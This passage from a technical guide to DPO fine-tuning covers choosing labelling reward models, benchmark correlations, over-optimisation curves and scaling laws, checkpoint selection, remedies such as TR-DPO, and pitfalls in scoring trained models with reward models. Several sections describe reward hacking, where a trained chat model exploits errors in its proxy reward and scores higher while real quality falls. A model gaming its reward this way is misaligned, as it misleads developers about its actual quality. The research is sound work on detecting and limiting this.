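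Four reward models produced chat models clearly better than the starting model. ArmoRM's chat model scored slightly higher than the starting model, but their intervals overlapped. The other four reward models produced chat models that scored slightly below the starting model. A developer who had picked one of these four would have completed a normal DPO run, and users would have noticed no difference.

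The reward model's size didn't predict the result. Nemotron, with 340 billion parameters, came last, and within the InternLM2 family, the 7-billion-parameter reward model led to a score 31 points higher than the 20-billion-parameter one. ArmoRM placed in the middle, although its labels had nearly doubled Llama-3-8B-Instruct's AlpacaEval 2 score in Meng and colleagues' experiments. The starting models and prompts differed, so the two results don't contradict each other, but a large gain with an AI judge may correspond to a small one with users.

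### Which tests predicted the votes

Frick and colleagues compared the nine Arena scores with many measures of the reward models. Plain accuracy on individual human votes predicted the scores best, with a correlation of 0.71 calculated from the figures in the table.

Tests of whether a reward model could rank whole chat models correctly barely predicted how well DPO would work with its labels, because DPO learns from single comparisons. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked the 20 models almost exactly as people did when its scores were averaged over thousands of answers, with a rank correlation of 0.95. But it agreed with people on only 56.6% of single comparisons, and the model trained on its labels did not improve.

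A reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories also predicted the result better than its average accuracy. The researchers divided the votes into categories such as hard prompts, coding and mathematics, and the correlation for accuracy peaked at 0.80 when they gave most weight to the low-scoring categories. They suggest that the chat model can exploit a weakness in any one area during training. Tests of whether a reward model scores correct answers above incorrect ones predicted the votes less well than accuracy on human votes did. The mathematics tests were the most useful of these.

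RewardBench, the most widely used test at the time, correlated negatively with the results. It contains 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, covering chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. The researchers had chosen reward models that did well on RewardBench, so the negative correlation does not mean that a low score is a good sign. A test can separate good models from bad ones but fail to rank the best, and developers need that ranking when choosing among leading reward models.

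All of these correlations are rough because they come from only nine reward models. The 95% interval around 0.71 runs from about 0.1 to 0.9. The researchers also tried a dozen measures in many categories, so the highest correlation is probably due partly to chance. Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B is a clear exception to the pattern, with the second-lowest accuracy on human votes but the fourth-best trained model. The intervals around the Arena scores account for the limited number of votes but not for variation between training runs. The experiment also used only one starting model and one offline method. Frick and colleagues warn that PPO, which has more opportunity to over-optimise, may need a different kind of reward model.

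### Later tests of reward models

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench. It has 1,865 prompts, most of them previously unpublished questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. The benchmark covers six areas, including factual accuracy, following precise instructions and "ties", which tests whether a reward model treats equally correct answers alike. Reward models that led on RewardBench score 20 or more points lower on RewardBench 2.

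Malik and colleagues tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how well reward models choose between answers. They had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers by Tülu 3 8B. The average quality of the picks across seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and chat had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' RewardBench 2 scores.

Training Tülu 3 8B with PPO, using 17 different reward models, gave much less orderly results. The model averaged 54.1 on nine tests before training and 60.3 after DPO. Very weak reward models gave poor results with PPO, but a higher score made little difference among those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2, which all brought the model to about the level of DPO.

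Some of the highest-scoring reward models did not help at all when they came from a different line of models than the chat model, for instance when the reward model came from Llama's instruction-tuned version and the chat model from Tülu's supervised one. Training the reward model on different prompts from those used in PPO also worsened the results. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to train their own reward model using a good one's recipe, instead of downloading the top-ranked one.

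Making pairs for DPO resembles best-of-n more than PPO, since the reward model picks from a fixed set of answers. The correlation of 0.87 may therefore be more relevant, but Malik and colleagues did not test this. Most of their tasks also have checkable answers, which is a different standard from users' votes. Two of the nine reward models from the Arena experiment, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B (75.8) and Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (73.1), appear near the top of RewardBench 2, although neither had produced a chat model that users preferred.

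*R-Align* (2026) confirms that accuracy alone is a weak predictor, using reward models that write out their reasons before giving a verdict. Their accuracy on three benchmarks, including RewardBench 2 and the human votes from Preference Proxy Evaluations, correlated only weakly with the quality of the models they trained. A score that also considered whether the reasons were sound predicted that quality far better, with a correlation of 0.95 on one benchmark. This suggests that some reward models reach the right verdict for reasons that fail on new answers. Ordinary reward models output only a number, so they can't be checked this way.

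Predicting training results from benchmark scores is even harder when users have different tastes. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow individual preferences. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.37 with the results of PPO training, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two older benchmarks of the same kind.

A small trial is a more dependable way to choose. The Arena experiment needed only 8,000 pairs to reveal differences between labelling reward models, and generating the answers, which takes the most compute, has to happen only once. Before labelling the full dataset, a developer can have two or three candidate reward models from different sources label the same answers, train one model on each set of labels, and have people compare the results. Keeping one good reward model out of this process leaves it available for scoring.

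## Deciding how far to train

Once the preference pairs are ready, the developer chooses beta, the learning rate and the number of training steps. These settings determine how far the chat model moves from the reference model. The model makes little use of the pairs if it moves too little, and becomes over-optimised if it moves too far. Finding the best stopping point requires measuring quality many times during training. Using people for this is expensive, so most of the evidence comes from experiments in which another model rates quality instead.

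### Over-optimisation measured with a gold reward

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They used 90,000 of the labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

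They optimised in two ways. One was PPO, with no penalty for divergence. The other was best-of-n, which leaves the chat model's weights alone but changes which answers users would see. Its KL divergence depends only on n:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Picking the best of 16 answers therefore amounts to 1.8 nats, and picking the best of 1,000 to 5.9.

With both methods, the gold reward rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the one that a 12-million-parameter proxy scored highest was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. Among 100, it was an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a definition of a pothole, with a gold reward of 0.55. Results for single prompts are noisy, so the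 researchers averaged over many. The gold model can also be wrong. It scored the pothole above the sponge, though most people would presumably prefer the sponge.

Two simple formulas fitted the average gain in gold reward, R. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, then:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

The constants a and b differ between the two methods. A higher a makes the gold reward rise faster, and a higher b makes it turn down sooner. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula can't hold very close to the starting point, because its slope there would be infinite.

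The reinforcement-learning curve peaks where its slope is zero, at ln d = a/b − 1. If a is 1 and b is 0.4 (illustrative values, not experimental ones), the peak is at d = e^1.5 ≈ 4.5, a divergence of about 20 nats. The gain falls to zero at d = e^2.5 ≈ 12.2, or about 148 nats.

| KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 1.52 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.71 |
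| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 40 | 6.3 | 1.66 |
| 80 | 8.9 | 1.11 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0 |

The gain stays within 8% of its maximum between 10 and 40 nats, so a developer who stops somewhat early or late loses little of it. In this formula, the gain falls to zero at 7.4 times the divergence at the peak, whatever the values of a and b.

Better reward models moved the peak further out. In the reinforcement-learning runs, a was the same for every size of proxy, while b fell smoothly as the proxy grew. Small changes in b have large effects. In the example, lowering b from 0.4 to 0.3 would move the peak from 20 nats to 106 and raise the maximum gain from 1.8 to 3.1.

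The amount of preference data mattered too. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons predicted the gold model's choices little better than chance. Above that threshold, more comparisons led to higher gold rewards and less over-optimisation. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave no higher gold reward than one pass, but a single pass over 8,000 did substantially better. The size of the chat model had less effect. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both reached their peak at almost the same divergence.

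Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the model and to over-optimise it. A change can add divergence without affecting quality, for example by making the model favour one of two equally good phrasings. A safe divergence for one training method is therefore a poor guide to another, and none of these values carry over to DPO.

The set-up was also simplified, since the proxies and the gold model all came from the GPT-3 family and the main experiments had no label noise. Gao and colleagues note that they measured only the mismatch between the proxy and the labels, and that labels can also differ from what people want.

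### The same rise and fall in DPO

DPO doesn't use a separate reward model during training, so it wasn't obvious that it would show the same pattern. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested this in 2024 on Pythia, a family of open research models, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each size with DPO, IPO and SLiC, and tried seven values of beta. SLiC is a related loss that ignores a pair once its margin is large enough. Each run made one pass through about 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the models' summaries of 256 other posts with the summaries in the dataset.

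With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the models diverged from the reference model. Most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs with loose control over this divergence did best after about 25% of the data, or 23,000 pairs, and then got worse as they diverged further. The researchers checked only a few points in each run, so the true peaks may have been somewhat earlier or later. They attribute the decline to the loss, which lets answers outside the dataset gain probability.

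IPO over-optimised less than DPO and SLiC, and at 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or no decline. This is better evidence for IPO's fixed target than the original bandit experiment provided. But IPO's models also diverged less from the reference model at the same nominal beta, which may explain part of its advantage.

Larger models also deteriorated less. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from its reference and began to deteriorate almost immediately. This differs from Gao and colleagues' finding that the size of the chat model hardly affected over-optimisation, probably because their reward model was separate and stayed the same size. In DPO, the chat model also computes the implicit reward, so a smaller model may learn a cruder estimate of what people prefer.

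Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula, with the win rate in place of the gold reward, fitted these results well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d did about as well, so the experiment supports a rise and fall in win rate but not this particular formula. A smaller test with Gemma-2-2B on Anthropic's dialogue data produced a similar rise and fall.

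More recent chat models also show this pattern. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. DPO's win rate against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2 rose during the first few epochs, or passes through the data, and then dropped sharply. In the Pythia runs, the decline began within the first epoch. The two groups used different models, tasks and settings, so neither result gives a general rule for the number of epochs. Both groups also measured quality with AI judges, and people might see a decline at a different point.

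### How much movement the data can support

A developer with 8,000 preference pairs should presumably stop training earlier than one with 300,000, but Gao and colleagues found no clean formula linking the peak to the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias derive one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026) by treating training as a selection problem.

Suppose that the true quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of n random answers then beats the average by about σ√(2 ln n). A divergence of K nats allows selection about as strong as choosing from e^K answers, which limits the gain to σ√(2K). The data set a second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so they can't reveal anything better than the best of those. If p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt, the gain can't exceed:

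$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The achievable gain grows as the square root of either the divergence or the log of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Increasing the divergence beyond that log does not raise the achievable gain, and it increases the risk of over-optimisation.

If p is 0.01, for example, the ceiling stops rising at 5.1 nats with 8,000 comparisons and at 7.4 nats with 80,000. Ten times as much data raises the ceiling's maximum by only 20%.

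To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model from Nvidia as the gold model. They generated 600 answers to each of 1,000 Chatbot Arena prompts with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and used the gold model's scores to decide 300 comparisons per prompt. They trained proxy reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then used each proxy to select from 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, either by best-of-n or by reweighting, which gives every answer a weight that grows exponentially with its proxy score. Reweighting approximates the exact solution of the classical objective without training a chat model.

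The highest gold reward grew slowly with the amount of data, M, as the theory predicts. For best-of-n with the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation between reward models trained on different amounts of data, compared with 80.3% for the square root of M and 57.1% for M itself. Across all ten set-ups, the square root of log M explained between 94.7% and 99.2% of the variation, even with noisy labels, where a third of the labels differed from the gold model's ranking. The fit held even though the gold rewards for individual prompts didn't quite follow a normal distribution.

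The exact form of the curve is less certain. Plain log M accounted for 99.0% of the variation in the same case, and with noisy labels it fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than the proposed law. The researchers also enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. Some of the improvement could come from the greater variety of prompts.

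Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and with trained chat models to future work. DPO may also use divergence less efficiently than selection does, as reinforcement learning did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. So the formula doesn't give a stopping point in nats for a DPO run, but it does give a reason to let a model move less when there are few pairs and to expect diminishing returns from collecting more.

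### Which readouts help choose a checkpoint

DPO software usually plots the loss, the implicit-reward accuracy (the share of pairs whose chosen answer has the higher implicit reward), and the average margin between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected answers. When computed on held-out pairs, these metrics seem like natural ways to choose a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model saved during training.

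Implicit-reward accuracy and the loss were both poor guides to win rate in the 2024 Pythia experiments. For DPO and SLiC, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found little or no relationship between implicit-reward accuracy and win rate. IPO showed a weak positive relationship, but only because larger models both ranked pairs better and wrote better summaries. The relationship disappeared among models of the same size. Both measures are calculated on answers already in the dataset, whereas win rate depends on what the model writes itself.

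Barla and colleagues likewise found that stopping DPO at the lowest evaluation loss did not select the best checkpoint. Held-out loss can also be a poor guide in supervised fine-tuning. *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three models at several checkpoints. Choosing by held-out loss would have selected step 600 for all three, but two of them did best on the actual tasks at the final step, 1,396, after the loss had been rising for some time.

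Some researchers still choose a checkpoint by how well it fits the preference data. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) keeps the checkpoint at which the largest share of held-out pairs has moved in the right direction, after adjusting for length. This rule finds the checkpoint that has best learned the dataset's preferences, but the evidence above gives little reason to expect that checkpoint to write the best answers.

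The loss is especially misleading when a developer compares different values of beta, because it depends only on beta multiplied by the gap between the two log-ratios. A gap of 5 nats with beta at 0.1 and a gap of 50 nats with beta at 0.01 both give a loss of 0.47. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) shows runs with nearly identical loss curves whose KL divergences differ several-fold.

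#### When the chosen answers become less probable

Plotting the two implicit rewards separately helps because the margin can grow even while the chosen answers lose probability. In *ACPO* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, the chosen answers' reward under DPO rose early in training and then declined to about +2, while the rejected answers' reward fell to −25. Nearly all of the margin of 27 came from suppressing rejected answers.

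Whether a fall below zero is a warning sign depends on the task. In the Pythia experiments, some fall in the chosen answers' probability accompanied improvement, and quality declined only after a larger fall. Tang (2026), in *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, reached a less forgiving conclusion with Qwen3.5-9B. The model acted as a customer-service agent that looked up records and changed bookings. Tang collected 161 preference pairs from points where a successful attempt and a failed one took different actions, and trained with 16 combinations of settings. Three of them show the pattern:

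| Beta | Learning rate | Steps | Reward of chosen answers | Margin | Accuracy on pairs | Result on the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 | +0.03 | 2.83 | 93% | best of the 16 |
| 0.20 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 150 | −0.28 | 3.93 | 91% | banking tasks collapsed |
| 0.15 | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 150 | −1.16 | 5.05 | 94% | lost earlier skills |

The model with the largest margin and the highest accuracy was the worst of the three. The first two runs differed only in length, and 50 extra steps turned an improvement into a failure. Across the 16 runs, Tang found that a positive reward for the chosen answers was the most useful sign of a healthy checkpoint.

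The two findings are compatible if a fall in the chosen answer's probability matters more when there are fewer good answers. A Reddit post has many acceptable summaries, so a model can move away from the dataset's wording and still write a good one. A customer-service agent often has only one correct next action, and if that becomes less probable, a mistake usually becomes more probable. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* makes a similar point about mathematics and reasoning, where few answers are correct. This explanation has limits, because a correct solution can be worded in many ways, and one of Yan and colleagues' models solved more mathematics problems as its chosen answers became less probable.

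Tang's evidence is also narrow because it comes from one model and very few pairs, and both the pairs and the test results came from the same set of tasks. The best DPO run raised the average score only from 0.338 to 0.355. A developer can still use the rule as an easy-to-check warning. If the chosen answers' reward turns negative, it is worth reading new answers from that checkpoint before training continues, particularly for tasks with few correct answers.

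#### Measuring divergence and quality

Unlike the loss, KL divergence shows how far a model has moved from the reference model. The developer can estimate it from the current model's answers to held-out prompts. The unit matters because some researchers report divergence per answer and others per token. A value of 0.83 nats per token adds up to about 250 nats over a 300-token answer.

Divergence is also a better basis for comparing runs than the number of steps. *GOPO* (2026), a reinforcement-learning study, stopped every model at the divergence that Qwen3-1.7B reached after 500 steps. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters reached it in about half as many steps, so a step count tuned on a small trial model can be too high for a larger one. Developers still have to judge the models' answers to find the best divergence limit.

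A practical approach is to save checkpoints often during the first epoch, including several before the 25% mark, and generate answers from each on the same held-out prompts. With only 256 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 points. If five checkpoints were equally good and their errors independent, the one with the highest measured win rate would appear, on average, about 3.6 points better than it was. The developer should therefore measure the selected checkpoint again on new prompts before reporting its gain.

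### Raising beta and stopping early

The simplest remedies for over-optimisation are a higher beta and a shorter run. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning experiments, a KL penalty, which corresponds to beta, had much the same effect as stopping early. The penalty made the gold reward level off sooner, and at a given divergence it raised the proxy score but not the gold reward. The researchers caution that this result may be sensitive to their settings.

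Early stopping usually takes less compute to try than tuning beta, because one run provides many checkpoints, while each value of beta needs its own run. Both seem worth trying, since the Pythia runs with loose control peaked early.

Beta also affects the speed of training. At the start of a run, the gradient for every pair is proportional to beta. Lowering beta from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore makes the gradient ten times smaller, even though it permits more change. Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate. With beta at 0.01, the final divergence was 0.54 nats per token. Lowering beta to 0.002 raised the divergence to 0.83, as expected. At still lower values, the gradients were so weak that the model hardly changed.

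Most developers use adaptive optimisers such as AdamW, which rescale the gradients and hide much of this effect unless beta is very small. At ordinary values, a higher beta should still keep the model closer to the reference. But if a run with a very low beta ends with a small divergence, the model may not have trained enough, so the result is weak evidence about whether that beta is safe.

### Adding a term to the loss

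Adding a supervised term on the chosen answers, one remedy for displacement, can also limit over-optimisation. It keeps the model close to answers in the dataset, instead of letting probability drift to answers nobody has compared. The method is still in use, for example in *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning*, which combines DPO with a supervised term weighted at 0.5 or 0.7.

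Barla and colleagues compared this remedy with two others on UltraFeedback. χ²PO adds a penalty that grows faster than KL divergence when an answer becomes much more probable than it was before training. PEPO, their own method, trains several small add-ons to the model on separate parts of the data and favours answers to which they all assign high probability. The table gives each method's win rate against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2, at that method's best epoch.

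| Method | Llama, 8B | Mistral, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO with supervised term | 69.7% | 72.4% |
| χ²PO | 70.7% | 82.8% |
| PEPO | 76.1% | 87.2% |

All three methods improved the starting models. With enough add-ons, PEPO's win rate levelled off in longer training instead of falling, so the choice of checkpoint mattered less. However, PEPO has to run every add-on to generate an answer, and it doesn't produce a single set of weights for further training. The researchers picked each method's best epoch on the same benchmark they report, which somewhat inflates all the figures.

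The supervised term did much worse in Im and colleagues' experiments, where two of the three models trained with it scored lower on the same benchmark than they had at the start. One of the two was an instruction-tuned model that may already have written better answers than those in the dataset. But the other had received only supervised training, like Barla and colleagues' starting models, so the term's weight and the learning rate may matter as much as the quality of the chosen answers.

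### Updating the reference model

In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) let the reference model change during training. Their method, TR-DPO, has two versions. The soft version blends a share α of the current model's weights into the reference after every step. The hard version replaces the reference with the current model every τ steps.

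The fixed reference is supposed to keep the model from drifting, but the researchers hypothesise that it leaves ordinary DPO stuck. Once a pair has a large margin, it has little influence on training, so if the chosen answer's probability has fallen by then, later steps do little to restore it. A hard update resets every log-ratio to zero, which gives each pair its full weight again. In a toy problem like the one Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues used, TR-DPO moved less probability than DPO to sequences outside the data.

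Tests on Llama-3-8B gave the results below. Each cell shows the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, followed by the win rate on Arena-Hard.

| Training | Base model after supervised training | Instruct model |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.2% / 15.9% | 40.3% / 32.6% |
| TR-DPO, soft updates | 27.3% / 21.3% | 43.5% / 34.7% |
| TR-DPO, hard updates | 27.7% / 20.2% | 42.8% / 32.4% |

The gains were large for the base model but small for the Instruct model, and hard updates did not improve the Instruct model's score on Arena-Hard. The DPO figures come from earlier experiments by Meng and colleagues, so differences in the training runs could explain part of the gap.

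A moving reference lets the model drift further from the original, so TR-DPO might just have the same effect as DPO with a lower beta. Gorbatovski and colleagues checked this by training Pythia 2.8B with both methods at several values of beta and measuring divergence from the original model. GPT-4 scored the answers to 150 provocative prompts for qualities such as correctness and helpfulness. The two methods scored about the same at low divergence. At higher divergence, DPO's scores fell, while TR-DPO's stayed higher and reached a higher peak. This suggests that TR-DPO does something a lower beta does not, though the test used a small model and one AI judge.

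The other Pythia results were mixed. TR-DPO beat DPO in eight of twelve dialogue and summarisation comparisons judged by GPT-4, using models of 2.8 to 12 billion parameters. DPO won the other four, including both summarisation comparisons at 12 billion.

The frequency of the updates mattered more than whether they were hard or soft. With hard updates every 64 steps, the 2.8-billion-parameter model lost to DPO on dialogue by 51.0% to 29.6%, but with updates every 512 steps it won by 41.8% to 34.2%. On summaries, soft updates with α at 0.8 lost by 75.4% to 19.0%. Yet the successful Llama runs used the same α for soft updates, and replaced the reference every 32 steps for hard ones. Developers who try TR-DPO therefore have to tune the update rate for each model and dataset. As with iterative DPO, they should also measure divergence from the original model.

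### Collecting new comparisons

All these remedies use a fixed set of preferences. Gao and colleagues also calculated the expected effect of dividing the same total movement into k rounds, with fresh human labels and a new reward model for each. Under their formula, this would add b·d·ln k to the gold reward. In the illustrative example that peaks at 20 nats, three rounds would add about 2.0 to a gain of 1.8.

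The researchers did not test this calculation, which assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances can be added together. The benefit depends on new labels from people, so the calculation doesn't apply to iterative DPO in which the same reward model labels the data in every round.

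## Scoring the trained model with reward models and AI judges

After choosing a checkpoint, the developer must then test whether it answers better than the model did before DPO. Most projects start by scoring answers with a reward model, an AI judge or both. These can compare thousands of answers cheaply, but their mistakes can favour the trained model, especially if the same mistakes shaped its training data.

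### A scoring procedure

The comparison needs several hundred prompts that resemble what users will ask and were not used in training or in choosing the checkpoint. The old and new models answer every prompt with the same system prompt, temperature and maximum length, because different settings can create a gap unrelated to DPO. In the original DPO experiments, for example, a higher temperature hurt PPO's summaries more than DPO's. The scoring reward model then scores every answer, and the developer subtracts the old model's score from the new model's on each prompt.

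The mean and the win rate by score both summarise these differences. The win rate by score is the share of prompts on which the new model's answer scores higher, with a tie counting as half a win. Each figure needs a confidence interval. Suppose the differences on 500 prompts average 0.4, with a standard deviation of 2. The standard error is 2/√500 = 0.09, so the 95% interval runs from 0.22 to 0.58. If the new model wins on 280 of the 500 prompts, its win rate is 56%, with a 95% interval from 51.6% to 60.4%.

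One answer per prompt doesn't show how much a model's answers vary between attempts. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this limitation in *DualEval*, which compares 18 leading models. Drawing several answers per prompt reduces the noise, but answers to the same prompt are not independent tests. The developer should average them within each prompt before computing the interval, or resample whole prompts, as Li and colleagues did. They drew 100 new sets of questions at random from the original set, with repeats, and estimated the ranking again each time. Even with 400 to 600 questions per subject, the 95% intervals for models in the middle of the ranking covered four to six places.

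### What a score gain measures

A mean gain of 0.4 has no unit of quality. Doubling all of a reward model's scores would double the gain without changing which answers it ranks higher, so gains from two reward models aren't comparable. Even with one reward model, the same gain can mean different things for different models and prompts. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, trained two models with DPO on two sets of prompts, and scored all the results with Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B:

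| Model and prompts | Mean score before and after | Gain | Win rate by score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, UltraFeedback | −5.47 / −3.12 | 2.35 | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HelpSteer3 | −8.39 / −5.89 | 2.50 | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | −10.02 / −9.25 | 0.77 | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HelpSteer3 | −10.43 / −9.06 | 1.37 | 66% |

Qwen gained 2.35 points on UltraFeedback and Llama gained 1.37 on HelpSteer3, yet their win rates were almost the same. By score, Qwen failed to win on about a third of the prompts, so its average gain on the rest was more than 2.35 points. Developers can see what kinds of answer produced the gain by sorting the prompts by score difference and reading the answers at both ends of the list.

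The win rate by score also differs from the rate at which people would prefer the new model, because it counts a tiny lead as a full win. If the new model scores 0.1 higher on every prompt, it wins 100% of the comparisons by score, but the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that people would prefer it only 52% of the time. The win rate by score can also be lower than the predicted human rate. A model that scores 4 higher on 40% of the prompts and 0.1 lower on the rest has a win rate of 40% by score, but a predicted human rate of 68%.

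Converting each difference into a predicted preference with σ and averaging the results gives a better estimate of the human rate. But this still depends on the reward model correctly predicting which of these answers people prefer, and training may have made correct predictions less likely.

### When the labelling reward model also scores the result

Suppose an answer's score is the sum of its quality and an error, which vary independently among the answers to a prompt, each with a standard deviation of 1. If the labelling reward model marks the highest-scoring of 16 answers as the chosen one, that answer will on average score 2.5 points above the mean. Only half of this lead comes from quality, and the other half comes from error, because the two contribute equally to the variation in scores.

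A chat model that learned to write such answers would gain 2.5 points on the same reward model, although its real gain would be 1.25. A second reward model with unrelated errors would measure a gain of 1.25 on average. Testing on new prompts would not reveal the difference if the original reward model still scored the answers.

Cai and Li's experiment is circular in this way, though for a defensible reason. They studied how to use the choices that chatbot users make when a website shows them two answers. Some users click carelessly, so the method shows answers from a stronger and a weaker model and keeps the labels of users who choose the stronger model's answer often enough. The researchers couldn't hire real users, so they simulated 400. Each simulated user sometimes picked the answer that Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored higher, and otherwise chose at random. The same reward model then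 scored the trained models on held-out prompts, and its scores determined every win.

In this simulation the reward model serves as the gold reward, because the attentive users prefer the responses it scores highly. The win rate of Qwen2.5-7B on UltraFeedback rose from 63% without the filter to 67% with it. This is fair evidence that the filter removes careless labels, but not that people would prefer the trained model 67% of the time. Cai and Li describe a reward model's estimates as noisy and warn against using its labels as a direct substitute for users' feedback.

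On two tests with fixed correct answers, the filtered model's score rose from 70.4% to 72.0% (MMLU) and from 87.0% to 89.0% (GSM8K). All the GSM8K scores are multiples of half a point, which suggests a sample of 200 questions. With a sample that small, a 2-point rise could easily be chance. The results give some reassurance that training did no damage, but these tests don't measure how well the model chats.

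Circularity is harder to defend when the aim is to show that a model improved. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained three models on UltraFeedback, starting from the supervised version of Tülu 3 8B. The first learned from the dataset's original pairs. For the second, the starting model wrote 16 new answers to each prompt, and the new chosen answer was whichever Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 scored highest among these and the original chosen answer. The third model continued from the second, with another round of new answers and selection by the same reward model.

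The same reward model also scored the results. Each model generated eight answers to every test prompt, and the model with the higher-scoring best answer won the comparison for that prompt. This compares the models' best answers, but a user normally sees only one answer. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of eight is about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean. A model with the same mean score as its rival but a 20% larger standard deviation would therefore gain about 0.28 standard deviations in this comparison.

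Kim and colleagues were aware of the risk of reward hacking and added four benchmarks to check for it:

| Training | Win rate by score against the first model | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | – | 64.0% | 58.9% | 80.5% | 76.2% |
| One round of new chosen answers | 52.7% | 62.9% | 55.2% | 80.8% | 76.2% |
| Two rounds | 58.6% | 61.6% | 57.1% | 77.0% | 68.6% |

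They concluded that there was no consistent evidence of reward hacking, but the benchmark table supports a less favourable reading. The model with the highest win rate by score was the worst of the three on MMLU, GSM8K and IFEval, and it lost 7.5 points on IFEval, which tests instruction following. Over-optimisation would produce this pattern, but a second round of training could also lower these scores whatever reward model had labelled the data, and the table has no control for this.

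Frick and colleagues' Arena experiment gives another reason to doubt that the 58.6% reflects users' preferences. In it, users liked a chat model trained on labels from an earlier version of this reward model no better than the original model.

### How often reward models agree with people

A scoring reward model from another source avoids this circularity, but it still has to predict people's choices. Li and colleagues tested two reward models on recent answers from Chatbot Arena. They used the publicly downloadable Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B and a private 32-billion-parameter model that the company behind Chatbot Arena had trained on more than five million human preferences. The table shows how often each model picked the answer the human voter preferred, with 95% margins of error.

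| Type of prompt | Pairs | Public reward model | Private reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 57% ± 7 | 74% ± 6 |
| Mathematics | 120 | 71% ± 8 | 88% ± 6 |
| Other expert subjects | 200 | 66% ± 7 | 72% ± 6 |
| Everyday questions | 376 | 60% ± 5 | 74% ± 4 |

The test excluded ties, so guessing would score 50%, and the public model may have done barely better than that on coding. No scorer could reach 100%, because two people often disagree about the same pair, but the private model's score shows that much higher agreement is possible. The private model's size and training data could both explain its lead. It probably also learned the particular tastes of Chatbot Arena's voters, which would help less if a developer's users wanted something different.

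#### When errors cancel

A reward model that is often wrong about single pairs can still be right about which of two chat models is better. Let w be the share of prompts on which people prefer the new model. The scorer agrees with people on a share a_new of those prompts, and on a share a_old of the prompts where people prefer the old model. The win rate it reports is then

$$w_{\text{measured}} = w\,a_{\text{new}} + (1-w)(1-a_{\text{old}})$$

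| Human win rate of the new model | a_new | a_old | Overall agreement | Measured win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 52% |
| 50% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| 50% | 80% | 40% | 60% | 70% |
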